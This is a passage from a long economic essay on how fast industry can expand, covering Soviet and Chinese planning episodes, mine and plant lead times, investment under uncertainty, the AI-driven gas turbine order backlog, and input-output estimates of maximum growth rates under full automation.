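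Much of the extra traffic came from the upheavals of those years, and the railways could not carry it all. Unshipped freight clogged them for three or four years. Farming did much worse. Stalin forced peasants into collective farms and deported those he called kulaks, who were supposedly rich. Output of livestock products fell by more than half. Because far fewer animals were left to pull ploughs, the government raised its target for tractors, which needed steel. Food rationing began in the towns, and in 1933 parts of the country starved.

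The planners also relied on foreign industry. When new plants opened late, the government made emergency purchases of steel, copper and machinery abroad. So even the 17% doesn't show how fast Soviet industry could reproduce itself from its own output.

### Could the first plan have worked?

Hunter tested whether the plan could have succeeded without the disaster on the farms and the world depression. He divided the economy into six sectors and used the planners' own figures for how much capital and material each needed. The capital a sector had at the start of a year limited its output that year, and about a quarter of the spending on new capital came more than two years before it opened. He then used a computer to search for any way of dividing output among the sectors, year by year, that would reach all the targets.

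The planners had promised that household consumption would rise by 43% while investment more than tripled. Hunter found no solution that met the plan's targets, even when he gave the economy eight years instead of five. When he kept the investment targets and let consumption fall, he found a five-year solution, but consumption would have had to drop by about a quarter in the first year and stay low until the last. He doubted that any government could have imposed this.

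In Hunter's eight-year version, which cuts consumption by about 9%, total capital grows 12% a year, from 60.5 billion roubles in 1928 to about 150 billion by the start of 1936. He warns that this is too optimistic, because with only six sectors in the model, a surplus of bricks can mask a shortage of turbines.

*Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan* (1975), a reply to Hunter, argues that he made the plan look worse than it was. The planners expected construction to get cheaper, so that each rouble would buy more capacity, but Hunter kept costs fixed. The criticism is fair when judging the plan's internal consistency, but it does less to show that the plan was achievable, because the cost savings were themselves only a target.

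To explain why the planners aimed so high, Hunter mentions fear of war and the fast growth of the recovery years, which made caution look foolish. In *Reply*, his answer to three commentators, he also finds it plausible that regional leaders pushed the targets up by lobbying for projects. Kornai later described this appetite for investment. Bad information seems to have mattered less. In *From realism to utopia*, Khanin estimates that industry fell far short of the plan in its first two years, and argues that Stalin's circle had enough information to see this.

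### Allen's more favourable reading

Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, thinks that Feldman's strategy worked. The share of producer goods used to make more producer goods rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. Allen simulated the Soviet economy, changing one policy at a time to see how much non-farm capital it would have had by 1939.

| Simulated policy | Capital in 1939 (billion roubles) | Growth from 1928 |
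|---|---|---|
| 7% put back, firms must cover their costs | 163 | 1.6% a year |
| 23% put back, firms must cover their costs | 259 | 6.0% a year |
| The same, with soft budgets | 318 | 8.0% a year |
| The same, with collective farms | 344 | 8.8% a year |
| What actually happened | 345 | 8.8% a year |

Most of the gain came from putting more capital goods back into heavy industry. Soft budgets, which let factories operate without covering their costs, came next. Kornai criticised them in economies with full employment, but in the 1930s the Soviet countryside was full of people with little useful work to do, and soft budgets let factories hire them even if they produced less than their wages. Collectivisation added only 8%, mostly by driving people from the land into the towns faster. If Allen is right, the Soviet Union could have had most of its rapid growth without the famine and the terror.

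Allen also estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter during the 1930s. Abram Bergson, using the data available in the 1950s, had found no rise. According to Allen, Hunter too later took a more favourable view. But a simulation result within 0.2% of the actual figure doesn't prove that the simulation has the causes right, because other combinations of assumptions might fit equally well. Allen's claim that the country didn't need to import machinery is harder to accept, because his model treats producer goods as one sector and so can't show whether Soviet workshops in 1930 could have made the particular machines the new steelworks needed.

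The later history fits Feldman's model less well. Soviet output grew by more than 5% a year until about 1970, then slowed to 2.0% a year in the early 1980s, although capital was still growing by 6.3% a year. By then the surplus of farm labour had gone. Some economists think that adding more machines per worker had come to add little output. Others blame a failure to innovate. Allen blames terrible investment decisions, made when the leadership no longer had spare workers to put into new factories. The disagreement matters for a self-reinvesting economy because machines that do workers' jobs would remove the problem if a shortage of workers had made the extra machines nearly useless, but not if bad investment was to blame.

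### China's Great Leap Forward

China tried to go much faster. At the start of 1958 its government announced that the country would catch up with British industry in fifteen years, and in August it raised the year's steel target to 10.7 million tonnes, twice the output of 1957. The official figures now look like this:

| Year | Steel output (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5.35 | – |
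| 1958 | 8.0 | +50% |
| 1959 | 13.9 | +73% |
| 1960 | 18.7 | +35% |
| 1961 | 8.7 | −53% |
| 1962 | 6.7 | −23% |

Output grew 52% a year for three years, faster than any national peak in the opening table. Over the five years to 1962, it grew 4.5% a year.

According to Wagner's *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, China in the early 1950s needed huge amounts of steel for railways and power lines, but large modern steelworks needed railways and power lines before they could make it. This gave the government a reason to try small ironworks near small ore deposits, which would be quick to build and put less strain on transport. In 1957 engineers at the metallurgy ministry recommended furnaces of 30 to 50 cubic metres for local needs, which Wagner thinks was sensible.

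The Communist Party then demoted or dismissed many of the engineers and economists who might have objected, and the targets rose sharply. The government planned 13,000 small steelworks in April 1958 and claimed that 350,000 existed by mid-September. Late that month Mao called on everyone in the country to make iron. MacroPolo (2018) puts the number of people making steel at about 100 million, up from fewer than four million. It dates this to 1959, but Wagner shows from magazines of the time that the mass campaign began in the autumn of 1958 and lasted only a couple of months.

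Running even a small blast furnace well takes a long apprenticeship, because workers have to judge it by its sounds, smells and colours. Only a few poor and remote districts still had people who could do this. Furnaces burning coal also tended to make iron that foundries could cast but that contained too much sulphur to be made into steel.

The best figures for the waste are for pig iron. In August 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai reported output of 13.7 million tonnes for 1958, including 9.5 million from modern plants. He left out another 4 to 5 million tonnes that was fit only for simple farm tools. So about a quarter of all the iron was useless for steelmaking. The government also later cut its figure for 1958 steel output from about 11 million tonnes to 8 million by excluding steel from traditional furnaces.

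Wagner disputes the usual story that all the small furnaces produced junk. The larger traditional ones in Sichuan and Hunan supplied useful iron to big steelworks, and he thinks most of the iron later found rusting in the countryside lay there because nobody could transport it. Even among serious small works, the cost of pig iron ranged from 108 to 852 yuan a tonne in a survey of 104. The mass campaign was over by early 1959, so it can't explain why steel output more than doubled over the next two years. Most of that steel must have come from proper steelworks, but the food supply failed.

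### Famine and the fall in output

*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces how the campaign led to famine. The government raised investment from 25% of national income in 1957 to 44% in 1959. In 1958 it recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957, and the number of farm workers fell by 38 million. In some places grain rotted in the fields because too few people were left to harvest it.

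Local officials meanwhile competed to report record harvests. The government believed that the country had grown 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958, when the true figure was around 200 million. So it took more grain from the villages, exported more, and encouraged farmers to plant less. Grain output fell 15% in 1959 and another 16% in 1960. The grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 182 in 1960. Hungry peasants were too weak to work properly, so the next harvest was even worse. Estimates of premature deaths from 1959 to 1961 range from 18.5 to 30 million, and the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* gives 30 million.

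An and colleagues attribute 16% of the fall in grain output to the weather and over 80% to the government taking too much grain and too many workers, although better machinery and fertiliser offset part of the damage. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, a later version of the same research, lower the government's share to 61%. The estimates depend on records from a period of widespread lying, so neither percentage is very precise, but policy accounts for most of the collapse in both.

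From 1960 the government moved tens of millions of people back to the countryside and began importing grain. Steel output then fell by almost two thirds in two years. The fall was partly due to a decision to put food first, just as the wartime cuts in aluminium were due to a decision to build fewer aircraft. But the government put food first because it could no longer feed so many industrial workers.

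### Which limits were physical?

Once demand no longer held back growth, both countries ran into limits that seldom appear in a market boom. The most physical of these was food. Someone who leaves a farm to work at a furnace still has to eat, and the remaining farmers have to grow the food. Poorer countries reach this limit sooner. Nearly 90% of China's people lived in the countryside in 1949, and they had little grain to spare, whereas the United States could send millions of people into the armed forces and war factories without going hungry. The famine itself resulted from decisions about how much grain to take, based on false reports of how much there was, rather than from this physical limit.

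Transport also limited production. China's gridlock came mostly from poverty, because a richer country would already have had the railways it needed. The Soviet backlog came more from political turmoil. The first plan allowed for 83% more traffic by 1933, but the upheavals of those years had more than doubled traffic by 1932.

Skills are harder to classify. Training a furnace master takes more than a month, which limits how fast an industry can find competent staff. But China made the shortage worse by dismissing experts and asking peasants to do specialists' work. Poor quality resulted largely from measuring output in tonnes, because a village that had promised a hundred tonnes of iron could meet its target with iron that no steelworks would accept.

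The Soviet and Chinese records probably understate how fast a rich and competently run economy could expand, because so much of the trouble came from poverty and bad decisions. But the Soviet steel industry also had the advantages of starting small in 1928, being able to buy foreign machines, copying existing technology, and having a huge reserve of farm workers. An economy without these advantages might not reach 17% a year even with much better planners.

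The Soviet planners also never came close to full reinvestment. On Allen's figures, less than a quarter of the country's producer goods went back into the industries that made them. In Feldman's model, growth rises with the share reinvested, so the Soviet record can't show what would happen at 60% or 80%. But the planners could not simply have redirected the rest to speed up growth. Some of it went into railways and housing for workers, and the clogged railways of the early 1930s suggest that heavy industry needed more of that kind of investment.

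## Construction times and investment decisions: why capacity lags behind orders

In a market economy, investors must expect a profit before construction starts, whereas Soviet and Chinese planners could order a steelworks without asking whether it would ever make one. When orders jump, buyers therefore have to wait for investors to decide and then for construction. They may also spend years in a supplier's queue before work on their order starts. Construction usually takes much less time than the total delay that people quote.

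### How long builders take

| Project | Usual time from start of construction to first output | A fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Cement kiln | 1.5 to 3 years | Beni Suef, Egypt: six kilns in about two years (2016–18) |
| Electric steel mill | About 2 years | Big River Steel, Arkansas: a little over two years (2014–16) |
| Blast-furnace steelworks | 3 to 5 years | Caofeidian, China: first furnace after 26 months (2007–09) |
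| Aluminium smelter | 2 to 3 years | Al Taweelah, Abu Dhabi: about two and a half years (2007–09) |
| Large mine expansion | 2 to 4 years | Cerro Verde, Peru: triple the ore-processing capacity in about two and a half years (2013–15) |
| New mine | 2 to 4 years, after a decade or more of preparation | Kakula, Democratic Republic of Congo: first copper about five years after discovery (2016–21) |

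The ranges are rough engineering figures, and owners date the start of construction from different stages. The times also leave out the months or years a new plant needs to reach full output. A few builders have been much faster, such as Kaiser, who built a wartime blast furnace at Fontana in eight months.

Construction time doesn't by itself limit how fast an industry can grow, since ten crews can build ten kilns in the two years one crew takes to build one. South Korea's state steelmaker began its works at Pohang in April 1970 and finished the first stage in 39 months, with a capacity of about 1 million tonnes a year. By early 1981 it had expanded the works to 8.5 million tonnes, growing about 32% a year even though each stage took at least two years to build. It used largely imported equipment for the expansion.

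Long construction times force investors to decide early. An owner who wants a smelter running in 2030 has to start building by about 2027, based on a guess about sales in the 2030s and 2040s. The delay also slows growth in an economy that has to build its plants from its own output, an effect studied with input-output models.

### Why new mines take so much longer

The data company S&P Global found that mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 had taken an average of 17.9 years to go from discovery to production, up from 12.7 years for mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 (*Average lead time almost 18 years for mines started in 2020–23*, 2024). The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated the average length of each stage for 35 large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 (*The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions*, 2021).

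| Stage | Average length (years) |
|---|---|
| Exploration and feasibility studies | 12.5 |
| Construction planning | 1.8 |
| Construction | 2.6 |
| Total | 16.9 |

Construction took only 15% of the time. Permits and finance have no separate rows because they overlap with the studies and planning.

People often blame permits for slow mine development in the United States, but federal review alone can't explain most of the delay. S&P Global's *Mine development times* (2024) puts the US average from discovery to production at 29 years, the second longest in the world after Zambia. The US Government Accountability Office (2016) found that federal agencies took about two years on average to review the plans for new and expanded mines that they approved over a five-year period, with individual reviews taking from one month to more than eleven years. The whole permitting process takes longer, because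 companies also need state permits and may have to fight lawsuits.

Finance comes late, because banks seldom lend for construction until the studies and permits are complete, and they often want sales contracts too. The owners of Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, raised $7.2 billion of debt in March 2014, after they had begun construction. They shipped their first ore in December 2015. That month the price fell below $40 a tonne, down from about $190 in early 2011.

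The 12.5 years of exploration and studies can include years of waiting, because a company may find a deposit, decide that it wouldn't pay to mine it, and leave it alone until the price rises. Rio Tinto got its first exploration licences at Simandou, a huge iron ore deposit in Guinea, in 1997, and the first ore left the country in late 2025. The mines needed a new port and more than 600 kilometres of railway, but builders did most of that work in about the last four years of that period. The earlier delay came from disputes over ownership, changes of government and the question of who would pay for the railway.

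In the first years of a boom, then, the lead time that matters is much shorter than 18 years, because mining companies can expand existing mines and build shelved projects in two to five years. If the boom went on for decades, they would run out of shelved projects, and exploration would start to matter. Even then, lead times could be shorter than 18 years, as the IEA put the average for Australian lithium mines at about four.

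### Why a full order book may not be enough

A steel mill or cement works lasts for decades, but its orders seldom extend more than a few years ahead. If the boom ends, the owner can't sell the plant for what it cost, because the only likely buyers are rivals with idle plants of their own. The owner can use the lorries elsewhere, but a kiln is worth little more than scrap once it is removed from its site.

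Suppose a plant costs 100. It will return 160 over its life if the boom lasts, but only 20 if the boom ends. With p as the chance that the boom lasts, and leaving out interest:

expected profit = 160p + 20(1 − p) − 100 = 140p − 80

The new plant pays only if the probability that the boom lasts, p, is above 80/140, or 57%. An owner who puts that probability at 50% will not build, even if his existing plant is running day and night.

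He may not build at 70% either. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that a firm that can invest later has something valuable, much like an option to buy a share at a fixed price. Building gives up that option, so the expected profit has to cover the value of waiting as well as the cost of the plant.

Suppose that in a year's time the owner will know whether the boom is going to last. If he waits, he builds only in the good case, so he never loses 80 on a useless plant. But he misses some sales at boom prices, and perhaps some customers, which costs him an amount L. His expected profit from waiting is p(60 − L). Building now is better only if

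140p − 80 > p(60 − L), which means p > 80 ÷ (80 + L)

| Cost of waiting a year (L) | Chance of a lasting boom needed to build now |
|---|---|
| 60 (waiting loses the whole profit) | 57% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

With L at 20 and a 70% chance of a lasting boom, the expected profit is 18 from building now and 28 from waiting. So the owner waits, even though the plant looks profitable.

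Long construction times can weaken this argument. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996) that uncertainty deters investment less when construction is slow, and may even hasten it. A firm that waits for proof of high prices before it starts building will miss several years of them, while a firm that starts early can stop partway if the outlook worsens, before it has spent all the money. In the table, L is then higher and the loss in the bad case is smaller.

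Customers can make the owner more willing to build by taking on some of the risk. If they pay deposits of 30 that he keeps when they cancel, he gets back 50 instead of 20 in the bad case. The chance of the good case that he needs to justify building then falls from 57% to 45%, or from 80% to 71% if waiting costs 20. The American government went further during the war and paid for aluminium plants itself.

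Besides fearing a bust, a firm may hold back because extra output would lower the price of everything it sells. Suppose it sells 100 machines a year at a profit of 10 each, and selling 20 more would lower prices enough to cut that profit to 8. Its total profit would fall from 1,000 to 960, before the cost of a new factory, so it would gain nothing by expanding even if it were certain that the boom would last. American steelmakers in 1940–41 had both reasons to hold back. The second reason is weak in an industry with many small firms, because each firm takes most of its new sales from competitors.

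### Ships ordered in a boom, and mines opened after one

Bulk carriers, the ships that carry ore, coal and grain, are useful for measuring the effect of time to build because owners trade used ships all the time. The price of a used ship reflects what buyers expect it to earn over the rest of its life. In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (2014), Myrto Kalouptsidi used the prices of used Handysize ships, a small class of bulk carrier, to estimate what shipowners expected a new vessel to earn. She then used these estimates to model when owners order ships and when they scrap them.

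As orders increased during the 2000s, shipyards filled up and the wait for a new ship lengthened. Kalouptsidi simulated the same market with a constant wait, and then with no wait. Freight prices fell at each step, while investment rose and became more volatile. If ships had arrived immediately, owners would have ordered more of them, and ordered them when there was cargo to carry. The high freight rates of the Chinese steel boom therefore came from both the delay in adding ships and the demand for ore.

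The wait also meant that many ships arrived too late. The Baltic Dry Index, which measures the cost of shipping bulk cargoes, fell by 94% between May and December 2008, while yards were still full of orders from the boom. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), found that owners invest most when earnings are high and tend to get poor returns afterwards. They think owners expect high earnings to last too long and forget that their rivals are ordering ships too. Investors who make these mistakes build too much, and shipowners evidently did not always act like the careful investor that option theory describes.

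Mining companies behaved like the shipowners until about 2012 and then became very cautious. Iron ore prices peaked in early 2011, but projects begun during the boom kept opening, and Australia's iron ore exports rose by more than 70% between 2011 and 2015. In January 2013 Rio Tinto wrote off $14 billion, mostly on aluminium businesses it had bought near the top of the boom, and its chief executive left. In 2015 the world's 40 largest mining companies made a combined loss, the first since the accounting firm PwC began tracking their results. According to PwC's *Mine 2017*, their capital spending fell from roughly $130 billion in 2013 to $50 billion in 2016, with a 41% drop in 2016 alone. Exploration budgets fell by about two thirds between 2012 and 2016.

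Spending on new mines fell because prices had fallen and shareholders wanted cash, not because engineers lacked the skill to build them. But a mine that a company shelved in 2015 could not produce copper in 2019, whatever the price was by then. If copper was short in those years, as Lynch believes, it was partly because investors had expected low demand a few years earlier.

### Gas turbines in 2025 and 2026

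Makers of gas turbines have been facing this decision since about 2023. Data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) have added greatly to demand for these turbines, which burn gas to drive generators. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan took 90% of orders for heavy-duty turbines over the past decade, according to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026).

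All three have been through an earlier boom. World orders reportedly peaked at 108 gigawatts (GW) in 2000, and buyers tried to buy places in the production queue from one another, according to the trade magazine POWER. The market was soon saturated. American orders then averaged less than 10 GW a year over two decades, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026). The head of Siemens Energy's North American business told a conference in 2025 that gas turbines had been "dead in 2022–2023", when customers doubted that any regulator would approve another one. American orders rose to 51 GW in 2025.

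The table compares earlier figures with the newest. The world order figures come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, as reported by The Vanguard USA, which also gives the wait in 2021. The figures for capacity and the present wait come from a Reuters report of November 2026. GE Vernova's total for mid-2025 comes from the company itself, and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) provides the total for mid-2026.

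| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| World orders | 58 GW (2024) | 100 GW (2025) |
| World production capacity | – | 60–70 GW a year; about 87 GW expected in 2028 |
| GE Vernova's orders and reservations | 55 GW (mid-2025) | 116 GW (mid-2026) |
| Average wait from order to delivery | About 2 years (2021, world) | 6 years (2026, United States) |

Most of that six-year wait is queuing. In 2021, when demand for turbines was low, the average order took about two years, so making and delivering a turbine can't take much longer than that, and the other four years are probably spent behind other customers. GE Vernova's figures imply a similar wait. Early in 2025 it expected its output to reach a maximum of roughly 20 GW a year by 2027, and at that rate 116 GW would take almost six years.

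Prices have risen too, though sources often confuse the price of a turbine with that of a whole power plant. pv magazine reports that Morgan Stanley analysts found turbine prices had doubled in three years, and that the American power company NextEra put the cost of a complete gas plant at $785 per kilowatt in 2022 and $2,400 in March 2025. According to Reuters, a well-kept used turbine now sells for $1.5 to $1.7 million per megawatt, against $2 to $2.5 million for a new one. Buyers therefore have much less reason for caution than makers, because they can get much of their money back by reselling a turbine they don't need, while a maker can't recover the money spent on an unneeded factory that way.

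In March 2025, Bill Newsom, the head of Mitsubishi's American power business, said that orders for gas turbines in the Americas had grown fivefold in a year and would have grown sevenfold if there had been enough factories (McDonnell 2025, *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren’t ready to bet on the AI boom*). Yet he planned to raise production by only about 30%. He believed that technology companies were ordering turbines they would never need, just to hold a place in the queue, and that any maker planning for all the forecast demand would end up with too much capacity. None of the big makers had announced a new factory.

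Tim Holt of Siemens Energy said that everyone in the business had lived through at least two booms and busts, which made it hard to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a feeling about AI. He also mentioned shortages of workers and specialised parts. His company had lost billions when it expanded its wind turbine business too fast and the machines broke down. So the makers were cautious partly because they were unsure about demand and partly because they were unsure they could expand quickly without making bad turbines.

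Gas turbine makers would have found the boom hard to foresee in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Its success was very little help in predicting how many turbines anyone would buy, and customers were telling the makers at the time that gas was finished. Critics still thought the makers too slow. A commentator in Modern Power Systems argues that the signs of a boom were already there in late 2022 and that makers didn't respond significantly until 2025.

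Gas turbine makers raised their expansion plans during 2025. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries decided to double its capacity within two years, Utility Dive reported. GE Vernova had been making 48 turbines a year and aimed for 70 to 80 by 2026. Siemens Energy began running its factories around the clock. By June 2026 its head of investor relations was calling the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Siemens Energy's chief executive told Reuters reporter Steitz that the company would keep adding capacity until 2030 but could do no more in the short term.

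These plans are still small beside the orders. Luckow expects them to raise world capacity by roughly 30% by 2030. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Reuters, expect capacity of 87 GW in 2028, 24% to 45% more than now, and demand of 129 GW. Both forecasts look low next to the makers' announcements, since by an estimate in Utility Dive, a doubling by any one of the big makers could raise world output by 15% to 40%. The forecasts may be lower because the forecasters doubt that the parts will arrive.

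Parts do limit how many turbines can be made. In POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts from EPRI said that the tightest upstream stages were the forgings for rotors and the blades for the hottest section. Makers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted them later on site. Only a few companies can make the large forgings, and many of them already supply several turbine makers, so a maker who signs up another supplier may only be taking forgings that would have gone to a rival. A forge owner faces the same decision as the turbine maker about whether to expand. He has to believe that the turbine maker will keep ordering, which depends on whether the data centres go ahead.

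Forecasts for later years give both of them reason to hesitate. Luckow expects new gas-fired capacity worldwide to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at about 60 GW a year until mid-century. Today's factories could supply almost all of that. If he is right, factories able to make 87 GW a year would be about 30% idle for most of their lifetimes. The comparison is rough, because part of a gas plant's output may come from a steam turbine and some new turbines replace old ones. Siemens Energy is more hopeful, expecting the market to reach 110 to 120 GW a year for some years, including 70 to 80 GW that doesn't depend on data centres.

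Makers have meanwhile moved some of the risk to their customers, who may have to pay up to 20% of an order's price to reserve a production slot. In December 2026 Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* ("GE Vernova expects an order book above 250 billion") reported on a contract for a power plant and data centre in Ohio, for which the Japanese investor SoftBank had ordered equipment for almost 8 GW. GE Vernova had already collected more than half of the money, although deliveries were due to speed up only in 2028 and 2029. A month earlier SoftBank had booked a loss of $3.7 billion after changing its purchasing plans for data centres, including the one in Ohio. Newsom's suspicion that some orders would not last therefore seems plausible. GE Vernova hopes to have 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, but expects only about 90 GW of that to be firm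 orders and the rest to be reservations.

The makers are also profiting from the shortage. GE Vernova's operating margin rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* ("GE Vernova keeps growing rapidly"), and its finance chief gave good prices and discipline in accepting orders as two of the reasons. The three companies have less reason to hurry than an industry of fifty small firms would, though this isn't proof that they are holding back to keep prices high. High prices do attract competitors. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that South Korea's Doosan has entered the North American market and Italy's Ansaldo has returned to it.

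### How low expectations turn into a shortage

Suppose demand for a material is 100 today and plants take four years to build. Investors expect demand to grow 5% a year, so they start enough plants to bring capacity to 122 in four years. Demand instead grows 20% a year and reaches 207. The industry can supply only 59% of that demand, entirely because investors underestimated its growth.

If plants take one year to build, equally pessimistic investors still expect 5% growth each year, but they base each new forecast on the actual level of demand. Capacity then covers 87.5% of demand every year, and output grows at 20%, as fast as demand. The same forecasting error causes a much larger shortfall in capacity when plants take longer to build.

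Limits on demand and limits on supply are therefore not always separate causes. Judging a shortage requires asking what would have happened if investors had foreseen it. Turbine makers and forge owners could have started expanding in 2022, so much of the 2026 queue stems from low expected demand. It is hard to say how much, because nobody knows how many skilled workers and good blades they could have found in time.

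An industry's growth after a shortage has convinced investors that more capacity is needed would be a better measure of how fast it can expand than its growth during the shortage, but investors may never be fully convinced. On the Jefferies forecast, turbine capacity will grow by roughly 11% to 20% a year between 2026 and 2028, with customers paying in advance and makers earning record profits. Even under these conditions, the makers still have to consider whether their factories will have enough work in 2040.

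## Input-output models: how fast industry could reproduce itself

Economists can estimate how fast industry could grow if investors never doubted future demand. The estimate depends only on what each industry needs from the others. A steel mill needs machines, a machine maker needs steel, and both need buildings and electricity. If all these goods go back into making more of the same goods, the whole set has a maximum growth rate, and government statistics contain most of the numbers needed to compute it.

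### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. Each column is a recipe for one industry, listing how many dollars of steel, electricity, transport and so on it buys for every dollar of output. These purchases don't include the mill itself, so a growth calculation also needs a table of the buildings and machines each industry owns, and another of how fast they wear out. A year's output then has four uses:

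output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

This is called the material balance. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Table A gives the inputs used up per unit of output, table D the capital that wears out each year per unit of output, and table B the stock of capital needed per unit of yearly output. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance becomes

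x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each machine uses up one tonne of steel. A tonne of yearly steel capacity needs half a tonne of steel in its buildings and half a machine. Capacity for one machine a year needs a tonne of steel and one machine. A tenth of all capital wears out each year. The economy owns 200 tonnes of steel in buildings and 200 machines, which it could use in any of these ways:

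| Steel made (tonnes) | Machines made | Steel left after making the machines | Growth the steel allows | Growth the machines allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 80 | 160 | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 160 | 120 | 40 | 10% | 50% |

In the middle row, the economy has 100 tonnes of steel and 100 machines left over, equal to half its existing stock of each. Replacing worn-out capital takes a fifth of this surplus, and the rest expands the stock by 40%. In the other rows, a shortage of one product limits growth to 30% or 10%, just as the stage with the least capacity limits a supply chain.

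With hundreds of industries, trial and error won't find the best mix. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute the maximum growth rate. The first step is to work out how much of each product it takes to build one unit of yearly capacity, including the inputs to those inputs and the upkeep of the plants that make them. In matrix notation this is M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. In the example, a tonne of yearly steel capacity takes 1.25 tonnes of steel and 0.625 machines, and capacity for one machine a year takes twice as much of each. Copying the whole economy in the middle row therefore takes 500 tonnes of steel and 250 machines. That is 2.5 years' output of both, so the growth rate is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4 a year.

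A mix of products that M multiplies by a single number is called an eigenvector, and the number, here 2.5, is its eigenvalue. The material balance rearranges to Mx = x/g, so 1/g must be an eigenvalue of M. If every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one such mix contains positive amounts of everything, and that it has the largest eigenvalue. The maximum self-reproduction rate is one divided by that eigenvalue. Hairdressing doesn't affect this rate once machines do the work, because it is then not an input to building things like steel mills.

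Rates written as "0.4 a year" compound continuously, so growth at 0.4 a year adds 49% in a year. The method is effectively Feldman's two-sector model with hundreds of sectors and all capital goods reinvested.

### What a delay costs

The example assumes that new plants start work the moment their parts exist. Suppose instead that each unit of capital yields a units of new capital a year, and that new capital starts work only after a delay. Capital then grows in proportion to the smaller stock that existed one delay ago. Ignoring wear, steady growth at rate g requires

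g = a × exp(−g × delay)

Because g appears on both sides, solving for it means guessing a value, putting it into the right-hand side and repeating until the two sides agree. With a = 0.8 and a one-year delay, g is about 0.49.

| Delay (years) | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Growth rate if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

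Construction delays slow growth most in an economy that could otherwise grow very fast. Doubling the productivity of capital doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but raises it by only a third if the delay is five years. In an industry growing at 3% a year, it makes little difference whether a mill takes two years or three to build, which is one reason builders today have had little need to find out how fast they could work.

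### Binder's estimate for American industry

The most detailed recent calculation is *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work people now do, but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. He uses the 2017 American input-output tables, which distinguish 398 sectors, and official figures on each industry's capital and its depreciation. He also includes public roads, water systems and power plants, because private industry couldn't run without them.

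The answer depends on how many hours a week the plants run, so he uses four levels. The first is how plants run now. "Full production" means no machine stands idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means staffing around the clock, with time off for maintenance and cooling. The fourth level, in the last column, is a theoretical maximum with no stops. Each row of the table includes the deductions from the rows above it.

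| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers at a cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Robots lower the rate only slightly because Binder expects them to be cheap. He prices a robot body at $30,000, roughly the price of a car, and expects it to do the work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. A $425,000 share of a data centre would replace about 130 workers. The data-centre figure rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls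 from 0.79 to 0.46.

For mining, Binder doubles the capital needed per unit of output, to allow for poorer ore and a costlier energy supply. Iron ore grade hardly matters, because the richest and poorest ores now in use differ by only a factor of about two. Copper matters more, since doubling the world's capital stock would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. But metal mines are a small part of the whole, and he puts the loss from poorer metal ores at only 0.02. Oil is the main shortage, as building four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. An all-electric economy would grow at about 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power. Both figures are based on projected 2030 costs, before any deduction for delays.

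The row for delays assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months corresponds to about a year of construction, because the first materials wait the whole year and the last ones hardly wait at all. Steelworks usually take three to five years to build, so their average wait is about two years. With waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before the deduction for mining. The rate would therefore stay high even with today's building times, as long as every project starts early enough.

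Consumption takes off more than any other deduction, and it depends on what people want rather than on engineering. Binder uses a standard formula:

growth rate = (maximum rate − discount rate) ÷ θ

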